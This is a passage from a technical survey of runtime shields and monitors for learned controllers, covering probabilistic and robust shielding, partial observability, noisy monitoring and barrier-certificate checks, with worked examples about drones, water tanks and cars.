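- It must eventually stop taking a "co-live" action, one that is harmless now and then but would prevent success if repeated for ever.
- If it keeps returning to the states where a "live group" of actions is available, it must keep taking some action from that group.

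At each step, the shield takes the agent's probability μ(a) for each action a and adjusts it with an enforcement parameter γ:

| Action | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0 |
| Co-live | μ(a) − γ × the number of times the agent has taken it |
| In a live group | μ(a) + γ × the number of visits to the group's states since the agent last took one of its actions |
| Any other | μ(a) |

The shield sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ and rescales again.

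Suppose the drone at its depot hovers with probability 0.9 and sets off with probability 0.1, where setting off is the only action in a live group, and that γ is 0.1 and θ is 0.05. After ten steps of hovering, the adjusted values are 0.9 for hovering and 1.1 for setting off, so the drone sets off with probability 0.55. After 170 steps, the probability of hovering has fallen to 0.05, so the shield removes that action and the drone is certain to set off. With γ at 1, the probability of setting off reaches 0.55 after one step and 1 after 17. An operator can change γ during the run, for example to make the drone head for a safe zone after an alarm.

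Anand and colleagues prove that a shielded agent that starts in the winning region meets its goal, either in every run or with probability one, depending on the template. The method needs the graph of possible moves, but not the rewards or the details of the policy. It covers all omega-regular rules, which include everything expressible in linear temporal logic.

This seems to conflict with Ray's theorem, by which a gate that never alters an obedient run can enforce only safety properties. The STAR does not have that strict form of transparency, because it changes the odds even in runs where the drone would have set off unaided. Anand and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. For any fixed number of steps, small enough values of γ and θ ensure that no history compatible with the goal becomes less likely by more than a chosen margin. With small values, however, the goal may take much longer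 to reach.

They measured this trade-off on 383 random grids in which a robot earned rewards in one region and had to keep returning to another. Each trial lasted 100,000 steps. As γ rose, the robot visited the required region more often and earned less, and the effect was stronger when the two regions were far apart. Simply making the robot's behaviour more random never raised visits above a low level. In a cooking game for two agents, computing the shield for a model with 2.2 million states took about an hour.

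The last test used a simulated lunar lander. Anand and colleagues trained a policy for 50,000 steps to land safely anywhere, then used a shield to make it land on a pad whose position changed from run to run. The lander's state has eight continuous dimensions, but the shield's model was a grid of 60 by 60 cells in which every command moves the craft by one cell. Over 200 runs, the policy landed on the pad in 10.5% of cases without a shield, in 31% with a shield that enforced only safety, and in 87% with the STAR. The improvement is large for such a crude model, but the 87% was obtained with a well-chosen γ, and the proofs do not apply to a lander that moves differently from the grid.

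## Shields for random and poorly known environments, from 2018

A worst-case shield can guarantee safety only from states in the winning region, and a random environment may have no such states. Some shields therefore limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling it out. A shield's model of the environment may also be wrong, so other shields learn the model from data or check during the run whether it still fits.

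### The risk of an action

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that can be retold as a drone delivery in three legs. On each of the first two legs, the drone can take a safe detour or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. The last leg has only one route, which also carries a 10% chance of a crash. Even if the drone takes both detours, it crashes in 10% of deliveries, so a shield that required certain safety would block every action. The operator has to set a limit on the crash risk for the whole trip, say 20%.

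Even when a shield can guarantee safety, it may have to block actions that are unlikely to cause harm. The worst-case shield for the water tank prevents the inlet from opening at 94 litres, although an overflow would take three worst-case seconds in a row. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same tank, but with random flows. An open inlet adds 1 or 2 litres and the drain removes 0 or 1, with equal probability in each case. With these numbers, opening the inlet at 94 litres leads to an overflow with probability (1/4)³, or about 1.6%. At 95 litres the probability is 7/64, or about 11%.

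A probabilistic shield calculates the risk of taking action a in state s as

Risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. V(s′) is the lowest probability of an eventual violation that any policy can achieve from s′, and it equals 1 if the violation has already happened. The risk of an action therefore assumes that the system behaves as safely as possible afterwards. On the drone's first leg, the two actions compare as follows:

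- Detour: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10
- Shortcut: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a shield that compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available. In state s, it allows action a if δ × Risk(s, a) ≤ V(s), where V(s) is the risk of the safest action and the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows every action. At δ = 0.5 it allows the first shortcut, because 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095, which is below 0.10.

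This rule does not keep the trip within the limit. The figures on the second leg are the same, so the shield allows a shortcut there too, and a drone that takes both crashes with probability 27.1%. With δ = 0.6, the shield refuses both shortcuts, although taking one would bring the total crash probability to only 19%. No value of δ permits exactly one shortcut, because the rule ignores what the drone did earlier. The rule fails differently in the tank, where leaving the inlet closed at 94 litres carries no risk. V is therefore 0, and the shield refuses to open the inlet for every δ above 0. A variant that tolerates a fixed amount of extra risk avoids this, but a controller that repeatedly accepts a 1.6% chance of overflow will eventually overflow the tank.

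### Why a shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues ask whether a better rule could give the same two guarantees as a worst-case shield. They define them for a policy, meaning a complete plan for what to do after every possible history:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded system violates the constraint with at most the permitted probability.
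- **Strong permissiveness:** if a policy already stays within the permitted probability, the shield never changes its choices.

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues have both properties when the permitted probability is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every permitted probability strictly between 0 and 1, some environment with only five states has no shield with both properties.

To prove this, suppose the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%, and a drone is equally likely to reach junction A or junction B. At each junction, the drone can turn left and certainly crash, or turn right and certainly arrive. A policy that turns left at only one of the junctions, whether A or B, crashes half the time, which the limit permits, but a policy that turns left at both always crashes.

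Suppose the drone arrives at A and chooses left. If the shield blocks this turn, it interferes with the policy that turns left only at A, so it is not fully permissive. If the shield allows the turn, it must block a left turn at B, or it would let through the policy that always crashes. But blocking left at B interferes with the policy that turns left only there. Either way, the shield lacks one of the two properties.

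The limit applies to all the runs a policy could produce, but the shield observes only one of them. More computing power would not solve this problem, because that run does not show what the policy would have done at the other junction.

### Compromises

Heck and colleagues construct several shields that give up part of one guarantee. Their *optimistic* shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible wherever the current run did not go. At each step, it multiplies the extra risk of the policy's choice by the probability of having reached that point, and adds the result to a running total. It intervenes when the total exceeds the limit minus the lowest achievable risk. The shield leaves every policy within the limit unchanged, but it also allows some policies that exceed the limit. In the example with two junctions, it allows a left turn at both A and B.

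The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It always keeps the system within the limit, but it blocks left turns at both junctions. The two shields also give different results for a drone that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the first shortcut. If the drone is careful afterwards, its crash probability is 14.5%, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss. If it goes on to take the second shortcut, the probability is 23.05%, so the pessimistic shield requires the detour.

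These shields differ in how they handle an unresolved verdict. When the choices so far are consistent with both a policy that stays within the limit and one that exceeds it, the optimistic shield allows the proposed action, while the pessimistic shield replaces it with a safest one.

A *saturated* shield lies between them. It is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. One saturated shield for the junctions allows left at A and forbids it at B, and another does the reverse. Neither is more permissive, so the designer has to choose. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but have no algorithm to compute one directly.

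The construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then considers choices one at a time from a log of the agent's behaviour. It adds a choice to the permitted set if even the most dangerous policy that the enlarged set allows would stay within the risk limit. The order of the log matters because adding an unimportant choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk to add a useful one later.

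The same construction works without a log if the shield updates itself between episodes. It then blocks a new risky choice when the agent first proposes it, and may allow it in the next episode. Updating mid-episode would break the guarantee. Starting from the same shield, it would find "left at A" safe to add in a run that reaches A, and "left at B" safe to add in a run that reaches B. Each addition is safe on its own, but together they allow the policy that always crashes.

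Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management task and two drone deliveries, one on a grid of 13 by 8 cells and one of 21 by 15. They compared them with a worst-case shield and with the δ rule in both its forms. The results below are for an agent trained to maximise reward without regard to safety, under a crash limit of 20%:

| Shield | Small grid: crashes | Small grid: choices allowed | Large grid: crashes | Large grid: choices allowed |
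|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Worst-case | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Fixed extra risk per action | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Updated between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 5.4% | 23.9% | 0% | 16.0% |

On the small grid, the shield built from a log allowed about three times as many of the agent's choices as the worst-case shield and still stayed within the limit. The fixed tolerance had no effect there. On the large grid, it did better than any of the guaranteed shields, but it has no guarantee, so an operator would have to measure the result to find out whether it helps. Shields that used the history did clearly better in the drone task, but in the power-management task a shield without memory did about as well.

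The guaranteed shields needed more computing resources. On the small grid, the one that updates between episodes answered about 700 queries per second, including simulation time, compared with 2,700 for the worst-case shield. The constructed shields used up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory. Since the tasks were small and the shields had the exact probabilities, the experiments do not show how well the method works with a large or inaccurate model.

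### When the probabilities are uncertain

Engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from data, and an estimate that is slightly too low can make a shield unsafe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval. The method samples every action in every state many times, counts the outcomes and computes an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. The shield then uses the worst-case values within these intervals.

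Their shield keeps a violation budget that starts at the permitted probability. With each action, the agent proposes a budget for each possible next state. The budget must be 1 in a state where the violation has happened, and at least the lowest achievable risk in any other state. The shield accepts the proposal if the expected next budget, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, is no more than the current one.

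In the three-leg delivery, the drone starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, the budget b for the second leg must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.2, so b can be at most 0.111. The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the drone takes the detour first, it keeps the full 0.2 and can take the second shortcut. The budget allows either shortcut but not both, which the δ rule could not do.

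Uncertainty makes the shield stricter. Suppose the data show only that the shortcut's crash probability is at most 15%. In the worst case, taking the shortcut even once brings the total crash probability to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235, so the shield blocks it. If more samples lower the bound to 11%, the worst-case total falls to 0.199 and the shield allows it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield accepts is safe for all probabilities in the ranges. Under some technical conditions, they also prove that a policy which is safe for all those probabilities can pass with little or no loss of reward. Heck and colleagues' proof that this combination is impossible does not apply here, because the agent gives this shield more information. The drone has to divide its budget of 0.5 before it learns which junction it will reach. It can assign 1 to A and 0 to B, or the reverse,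 so it also sets a budget for the junction it will not visit. A bought-in policy does not provide these budgets, so an engineer would have to add a component that chooses them, and a poor division would make the shield refuse harmless actions.

Samples alone cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, so the method must be given either the set of possible transitions or a minimum probability that every possible transition meets.

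The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game. The shields learned from between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, with an overall confidence of 95%. The experiments compared the robust shields with one that used the true probabilities and one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. With small to moderate samples, the shield that treated estimates as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit. The robust shields met the limit throughout, and their rewards approached those of the shield with the true probabilities as the samples grew. In a slippery version of Pacman, the probability ranges from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes and each result averages three training runs, so the proof is stronger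 evidence of safety than the measured rates.

### Learning the model during training

Waga and colleagues consider an environment that nobody has a model of. Their dynamic shield learns an automaton of the environment while the agent trains, computes a safety game from it, and repeats this periodically as more data arrive.

The learning algorithm first stores all recorded event sequences as a tree, with a branch for each sequence. It then merges states that seem to behave alike, which lets the shield generalise. If opening the inlet once led to an overflow, the shield can also block that action in other situations that the automaton treats as equivalent, even if the agent has never tried it there.

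The standard algorithm merges two states unless it finds a counterexample. Early in training there is little data, so most of the resulting generalisations would be wrong, and the algorithm often labels safe actions unsafe. Waga and colleagues merge states only when they share a long enough stretch of behaviour. Their shield also allows actions that the agent has never tried, since the agent could not learn anything otherwise.

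The dynamic shield of Waga and colleagues gives a much weaker guarantee than a shield with a given model, because the agent usually has to cause a violation before the shield can prevent similar ones. They compared it with unshielded training and with "safe padding", which also learns a model but keeps every observed state separate. The dynamic shield significantly reduced the number of violations during training and often led to a better final controller, but it needed some additional computing time. The method is useful in a simulator or on sturdy equipment, but not where even one violation is unacceptable.

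### Bounds that tighten during the run

Sometimes an engineer knows the laws that govern a system but not all the numbers in them. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove in advance that a shield is safe for a family of models, and the shield then narrows down that family while the system runs.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. The learned controller commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can count on a braking rate of at least

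b = (lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ),

and from speed v it needs at most v²/2b to stop. The shield allows a command only if the train could still stop in time after following it for one control cycle.

Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. If θ is known only to be at least 0.5 and φ at most 0.1, the shield has to allow 500 metres for braking. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.9 and lower the bound on φ to 0.05, about 235 metres is enough, and the controller can accelerate in many situations where the shield previously overrode it.

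To keep these updates safe, the engineer must prove that better bounds can never turn a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one. The engineer must also prove, for each rule that updates a bound, that the new value follows from the stated assumptions. For a track of unknown slope, for instance, the assumptions limit how much the slope's effect on the train can change per metre. A bound at one position therefore gives a slightly looser bound at nearby positions, and the rule for calculating it follows from the assumption.

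Because measurements are noisy, rules that use them have a small probability of producing a wrong bound, so the guarantee for the whole system is probabilistic. Feng and colleagues applied the framework to four case studies, including some in which the agent learns how to use its allowance for statistical error. The method requires more expert work than the others, because a person has to write the model and carry out the proofs, but the shield does very little computation during the run. A train whose response to braking is not linear falls outside the family of models, however many measurements the shield takes.

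### Checking whether the world matches the model

A shield can also test its assumptions. Justified speculative control, which Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018, adds a second monitor to do this. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain how the two monitors work together.

The engineer models the controller's permitted actions and the physical environment, and proves that together they are safe for runs of any length. The ModelPlex tool then turns the proved model into formulas that a program can evaluate during the run. In a simple case, a controller must keep a car's position p positive, and it sets the car's velocity v directly at least once every T seconds. The resulting check on an action is p + Tv > 0.

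The controller monitor applies such a check to the learned system's proposals. A neural network often assigns a probability to every action, so the shield can pick the most probable action that passes instead of a fixed substitute. The model monitor checks whether the model permits the latest change in the environment. The shield restricts the network only while this check passes, because the proof does not apply otherwise. If the car ahead moved in a way that the model excludes, for example, the shield would leave the decision to the network.

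Like the "paradise state" of Alshiekh and colleagues, this gives the learned system the most freedom when the model has failed. One argument for this is that the fallback is not proven safe in such a situation either, and the network may have learned something useful about it. Slowing the car down would be more cautious, but that choice would also lack a proof.

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a highway simulator in which a neural network drove a car behind another one in a single lane and could brake, keep its speed or accelerate. They had proved a controller safe for this task from the written specification. In early experiments, however, the simulator differed so much from the model that the model monitor would have switched off the shield in most of the state space.

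They therefore reduced the model monitor to its most safety-critical part, which checks only whether the car could still avoid a collision by braking. Suppose both cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 metres per second, the car ahead can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, and the car behind can rely on 5. The car ahead then stops after about 56 metres and the one behind after 90, so their positions must be more than about 39 metres apart, including one car length. The reduced check keeps the shield active but no longer detects movements that contradict the model, so the proof does not fully cover the shielded car.

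A separate inspection of the simulator showed how such differences can arise. According to the specification, "brake" always slows the car, but in the supplied configuration it only lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that controlled the brakes directly. A verification tool still found situations in which it drove unsafely, and 538 of these ended in a crash in the default simulator. This network needed a shield, but the original model monitor would have disabled it most of the time.

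### Repairing the controller before the run

An engineer who can change the controller may be able to remove the unsafe behaviour in advance. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that returns either a repaired controller with a safety certificate or UNKNOWN. It applies to controllers that divide their inputs into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each.

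At each step, ReachECO calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach and may contain others. If this set includes an unsafe state, the method looks for other actions that would avoid it. If no action at that step would work, the method goes back one step and searches again. It then looks for a single controller that satisfies all the corrections, since two of them may require different actions in the same cell.

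The method returns UNKNOWN if it gets back to the start without finding a safe continuation, or if the corrections needed there contradict each other. The controller may still be safe or repairable, because the calculated set may include states the real system never reaches, and the search may not have tried every action. A more precise calculation or a wider search might resolve the verdict, but waiting for more events cannot. In the meantime, an operator could use a runtime shield or not deploy the controller.

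Kresse and colleagues prove that every controller the method returns is safe within the model for the period its certificate covers. In their main experiment, a car had to avoid hitting a slower car travelling at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and certified them for unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

The runtime depended heavily on how much information the method had about states from which a collision is unavoidable. On a smaller version of the task, the method averaged 163 seconds without collecting this information, 29 when it identified these states as it ran, and 3 when it started with the exact set. On the full version with the exact set, it took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour. Two baselines that retrained the controller on the failures also obtained certificates, but they took 25 and 1,760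 seconds and changed about 97% and 48% of its behaviour, respectively. When the methods had only the definition of a collision, ReachECO succeeded in 19 seconds, while the fine-tuning baseline, STLGym, produced no certified controller.

In another task, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, but the calculation could not certify it. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained the certificate. The test runs had almost never visited several of these cells. The repair may have removed a rare failure that the tests missed, or only a false alarm caused by the imprecise calculation, and the certificate does not show which. Both the repair and the certificate rely on the model of the car, so a mismatch like the one in the highway simulator would undermine them too.

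## Unresolved verdicts caused by poor observation, from 2022

The shields described so far have exact information about the current state, even when what happens next is uncertain. In practice, a shield relies on gauges, cameras and logs, which can be imprecise, incomplete or wrong. It can still reach a definite verdict if that verdict holds for every state that fits the evidence. Otherwise, the verdict is unresolved.

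### Combining facts when some are unknown

The logician Stephen Cole Kleene drew up rules for combining statements when the truth of some of them is unknown. The database language SQL uses the same rules to handle missing values.

| A | B | A and B | A or B | not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | False |
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True | False |
| True | False | False | True | False |
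| Unknown | True | Unknown | True | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | False | False | Unknown | Unknown |
| False | True | False | True | True |
| False | Unknown | False | Unknown | True |
| False | False | False | False | True |

A result is definite only when the unknown part could not change it. Suppose a message from the office assistant needs both a manager's approval and a recipient on the client list, and the approval log is unreadable. If the recipient is not on the list, the combined condition is false whatever the log contains, so the shield can refuse the message at once. If the recipient is on the list, the result is unknown until somebody recovers the log.

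The truth tables never turn an unknown into a wrong definite answer, but they can give "unknown" when a definite answer is correct. If the water tank's gauge shows only that the level is 93 or 94 litres, then "at most 93" and "at least 94" are both unknown, so the table for "or" gives unknown for the pair, even though one of them must be true. As with unresolved verdicts in temporal logic, this happens because the result depends only on the truth values of the two statements, not on how the statements are related.

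### Checking every possible state

A shield can keep such connections by listing the states that fit the observations and testing the proposed action in each one. The verdict is "safe" if the action is safe in all of them, "unsafe" if it is safe in none, and "unresolved" otherwise. This takes more computation than Kleene's tables because the set of possible states can be large.

Suppose the tank's inlet is closed and free to open, and the gauge can be wrong by up to 2 litres. Opening the inlet is safe when the true level is 93 litres or less.

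| Gauge reading | Possible true levels | Verdict on opening the inlet |
|---|---|---|
| 91 or below | All at most 93 | Safe |
| 92 to 95 | Some at most 93, some above | Unresolved |
| 96 or above | All at least 94 | Unsafe |

A cautious shield keeps the inlet closed in both the second and the third row. At a reading of 94, somebody could measure the tank by hand, find 93 litres and let the shield release the command, whereas at 96 a more precise measurement can only confirm the refusal. Withholding the command is harmless here because leaving the inlet closed is certain to be safe at any reading of 4 or more.

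Earlier readings can narrow the set of possible levels. A reading of 92 on its own allows true levels from 90 to 94, so the verdict is unresolved. But if the gauge showed 90 a second earlier and the inlet stayed closed, the level was at most 92 then and cannot have risen. The true level must therefore be between 90 and 92, so opening the inlet is safe.

If the gauge had jumped from 90 to 97 with the inlet closed, no level would fit both readings, so either the gauge or the model of the tank would have to be wrong. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) gives this case a separate verdict. In that framework, a definite verdict is final as long as the observations fit the assumptions, but changes to the separate verdict once the observations contradict them.

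However, testing actions state by state is not enough. If the gauge reads 47 litres but could be off by as much as 47, the level might be 1, where the inlet must open, or 94, where it must stay closed. There is a safe action for each state, but no single action is safe in both. A shield therefore has to look ahead and avoid such sets of states, just as shields for known states avoid individual losing states.

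### Shields for partly observed environments

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built a shield that tracks the "belief support", the set of states the system might be in. After each action and observation, the shield computes which states the action could have led to and keeps those that fit the observation. A belief support is winning if some policy, using only observations, is certain to avoid every bad state and reaches the goal with probability one. The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could follow is also winning.

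Like the abstraction behind the tank's shield, the shield's model of the environment needs no probabilities and may include transitions that cannot occur, but it must include every one that can. To guarantee that the agent can also reach its goal, the model must list exactly the possible transitions, and the agent must keep trying every allowed action, because the shield does not guide it towards the goal.

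Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six grid tasks with several learning algorithms. In one task, the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The agent sees only nearby cells but can spend a turn scanning the whole grid. In one illustrated run, the shield blocked moves to the south and east because the robot might have been there, so the agent scanned instead, which narrowed down the robot's possible positions. Taking a measurement like this is often a better response to uncertainty than proposing the same move again or waiting.

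The table gives the number of violations for one algorithm, REINFORCE, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation in each.

| Agent | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed abruptly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

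Giving the agent the belief support as an extra input, without a shield, helped it learn but did not make it safe. The zeros in the table follow from the proof because the shield's list of transitions was correct. The results for phasing out the shield are more informative, since they show that the agent learned to imitate most, but not all, of the shield's decisions.

In the task with the faster robot, the shield mostly blocked moves with a very low risk of collision, so the shielded agent earned only slightly more reward than the unshielded one. An agent that chose at random from the allowed moves reached the door in just 8% of runs, compared with about 1% without the shield.

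### Finer kinds of "unknown"

A single verdict of "unknown" does not help a shield decide whether to keep waiting. Ferrando and Malvone (2024) divide this verdict into four in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*. Their example is a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste with a camera that sometimes cannot distinguish a cut from a rust stain.

An ordinary monitor treats a missing fact as false. Suppose the rover passes a barrel with a cut and drives on to the next one, but the camera's report does not mention the cut. A monitor for the rule "at some point, the rover inspects an undamaged barrel and continues to the next" will wrongly return "satisfied". Ferrando and Malvone therefore record each fact as true, false or missing. If the camera cannot separate cuts from stains, the record says "present" only when both are there and "absent" only when neither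 is. The monitor then returns one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | What the monitor may still find, given what it can see |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | Only that the rule holds |
| Violated | Only that the rule is broken |
| Undefined | Neither; the question will stay open |
| Unknown, but never violated | That the rule holds, or nothing definite |
| Unknown, but never satisfied | That the rule is broken, or nothing definite |
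| Unknown | Any of these |

For the damaged barrel, the new monitor returns "unknown, but never violated". Whenever it returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with complete information would provably return the same verdict. The "undefined" verdict is useful for a shield that withholds outputs, because it means waiting is pointless unless the sensors change.

Ferrando and Malvone also give the monitor a fixed budget for better observation, which it uses on the distinctions that matter most to the rule. Separating cuts from stains might take 2 units and separating types of radiation 3. The monitor can make different distinctions at different times. In one example, a budget of 3 cannot cover both distinctions at once, so the monitor first identifies the radiation, then looks for cuts, and detects a violation. It would have missed the violation in the opposite order. The result therefore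 depends on the scoring formula that ranks the distinctions, which the designer can choose from several options.

Bollig asks in advance whether an observer will ever be able to detect a hidden fault. His examples can be retold with a machine whose light is normally green:

- If the light turns red two steps after every fault, an observer who waits two steps always knows whether there was a fault.
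- If the light stays green after a fault, the observer can never find out.
- If the light turns red at some point after every fault, but with no limit on the delay, the observer eventually learns of every fault. In a healthy machine, however, the light stays green for ever, and the observer can never exclude a fault that has yet to show.

Bollig calls the first and third machines "diagnosable" because every fault eventually becomes known. But a shield that withheld outputs until it could exclude a fault would work only with the first machine, because with the third it would wait forever whenever nothing was wrong. A designer should therefore check both that the system is diagnosable and that there is a limit on how long a fault can take to become known.

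### Noise between the system and the monitor

Noise can also damage events on their way to the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention messages from a Mars rover that arrive out of order and lost drone telemetry that leads to spurious readings. Their logic describes four kinds of noise: lost events, corrupted events, repeated events, and neighbouring events that swap places. One can use it to ask which rules are immune to a given kind of noise and when a monitor's verdict is trustworthy despite the noise.

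The answers differ even among the simple rules for the tank and the assistant:

| Noise | Level always in range | No message before an approval | Inlet keeps its position for three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost event | Can hide a violation | Can hide or invent one | Can hide or invent one |
| Events out of order | No effect | Can hide or invent one | Can hide or invent one |
| Repeated event | No effect | No effect | Can hide a violation |
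| Corrupted event | Can hide or invent one | Can hide or invent one | Can hide or invent one |

Under the approval rule, losing the record of an approval makes a permitted message look like a violation, and losing the record of a message sent before approval hides a real violation. Repeating an approval changes nothing. Under the three-second rule, a repeated reading can make two seconds look like three.

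These errors are dangerous because a monitor that does not allow for lost events returns a definite verdict, such as "violated", with no sign that anything is missing. To be sound, the monitor must account for every run that could have produced the record it received, which leaves many verdicts unresolved. Numbering the events addresses part of the problem with little overhead, since it reveals missing, reordered and repeated events.

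A monitor can also estimate what happened during a known gap in its observations. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) describes a method that uses a hidden Markov model, which gives the probability of each transition between a program's hidden states and of each visible event in a given state. During a gap, the method updates its estimate of the state from the transition probabilities alone, and corrects it when events arrive again. The result is a probability, so the designer must still decide how much doubt is acceptable before the shield releases an output.

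### Alarms that need more than one observation

Some monitors check a mathematical argument for safety instead of the rule itself. The argument uses a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns each state a number. A condition on how B changes keeps that number on the safe side of a threshold. Engineers often train B as a neural network, so the condition may fail in states that training did not cover.

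*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses a barrier function B that is negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is not negative, its rate of change plus B itself must be at least zero, so any fall in B must slow as B approaches zero. The monitor has no model from which to calculate the rate, so it waits for the next observation and divides the change in B by the time elapsed. If B falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in a tenth of a second, the rate is −2. Adding the starting value of 0.5 gives −1.5, which breaks the condition although the system is still safe. Shorter intervals make the estimate more accurate.

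The monitor therefore gives its verdict on each moment only at the next one, after the system has acted. This may leave enough time to brake a vehicle observed many times a second, but it is too late for deciding whether to release an e-mail. Yu and colleagues add a second monitor, which estimates how much time remains before a violation and warns if there is too little. They use both monitors to collect data for retraining the controller and the certificate, without assuming that a safe fallback exists.

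In a system with random disturbances, even two observations are weak evidence, because B can move the wrong way by chance. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore accumulates evidence over many steps. It uses the opposite scale, where B is at least 1 in unsafe states and must not rise on average. If this condition holds, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most B's initial value.

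The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. After each step, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (new value of B − old value of B),

where it chooses the weight λ before it sees the new value. The weight must be small enough that the factor cannot become negative. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen limit on false alarms. If the certificate is valid, each factor averages at most 1, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the probability of ever reaching 1/α to α. This holds however often the monitor checks the score during a run.

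Suppose λ is 20 and α is 5%, so the alarm goes off at a score of 20. If B rises by 0.01 at every step, the score grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and passes 20 after 17 steps. If B instead alternates between rising and falling by 0.01, the score is multiplied by 1.2 and 0.8 in turn, so it slowly shrinks.

An alarm is evidence that the certificate is invalid, but Cao and colleagues stress that it does not predict that the system is about to become unsafe. The absence of an alarm isn't evidence that the certificate is valid, because α limits false alarms but not missed ones. The monitor can therefore move from "unresolved" to "violated" but never to "satisfied". The limit applies to each run separately, so an operator with 100 runs and a valid certificate should still be prepared for around five false alarms.

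Cao and colleagues also tried the monitor on a robot policy that turns images and instructions into movements. The monitor, combined with a predefined intervention, reduced the number of unsafe runs and added an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step. It still takes time to gather evidence, so a system that becomes unsafe in three steps may do so before the score changes much.

### A network that can answer "unknown"

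A neural network can learn to predict verdicts before the evidence is complete, but a missing input may switch its answer from "safe" to "unsafe" or back. In *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) designed a network to prevent this. After training the network, they convert it into a circuit of logic gates whose inputs and outputs are −1 for false, 0 for unknown and +1 for true. The circuit has a memory whose values all start as unknown.

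There are 19,683 possible gates with two such inputs, and 197 of them are "information-monotone". If one input of such a gate becomes unknown, its output either stays the same or becomes unknown, but never flips. Kleene's "and", "or" and "not" all belong to this group. Damera and colleagues prove two properties of circuits made entirely of information-monotone gates:

- If all inputs and the whole memory are unknown, the output is unknown, provided that no gate has a constant output.
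- At any step, with the memory held fixed, losing an input can make a verdict unknown but can't reverse it.

The test used 816 simulated runs of 20 steps through a maze. Each of six rules combined conditions such as "heading for the goal" and "safe" with short time limits. Damera and colleagues trained the circuit on two kinds of labels. One kind used the exact measurements, while the other first rounded every measurement to true, false or unknown, so that the circuit learned to give only answers its inputs could support. The figures are averages over the six rules:

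| Monitor | Correct verdicts | Verdicts not reversed when one input is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluation of the data so far | 38.2% | Not reported |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 71.4% | 91.3% |
| Ternary circuit, exact labels | 69.8% | 91.7% |
| Ternary circuit, rounded labels | 64.0% | 96.7% |

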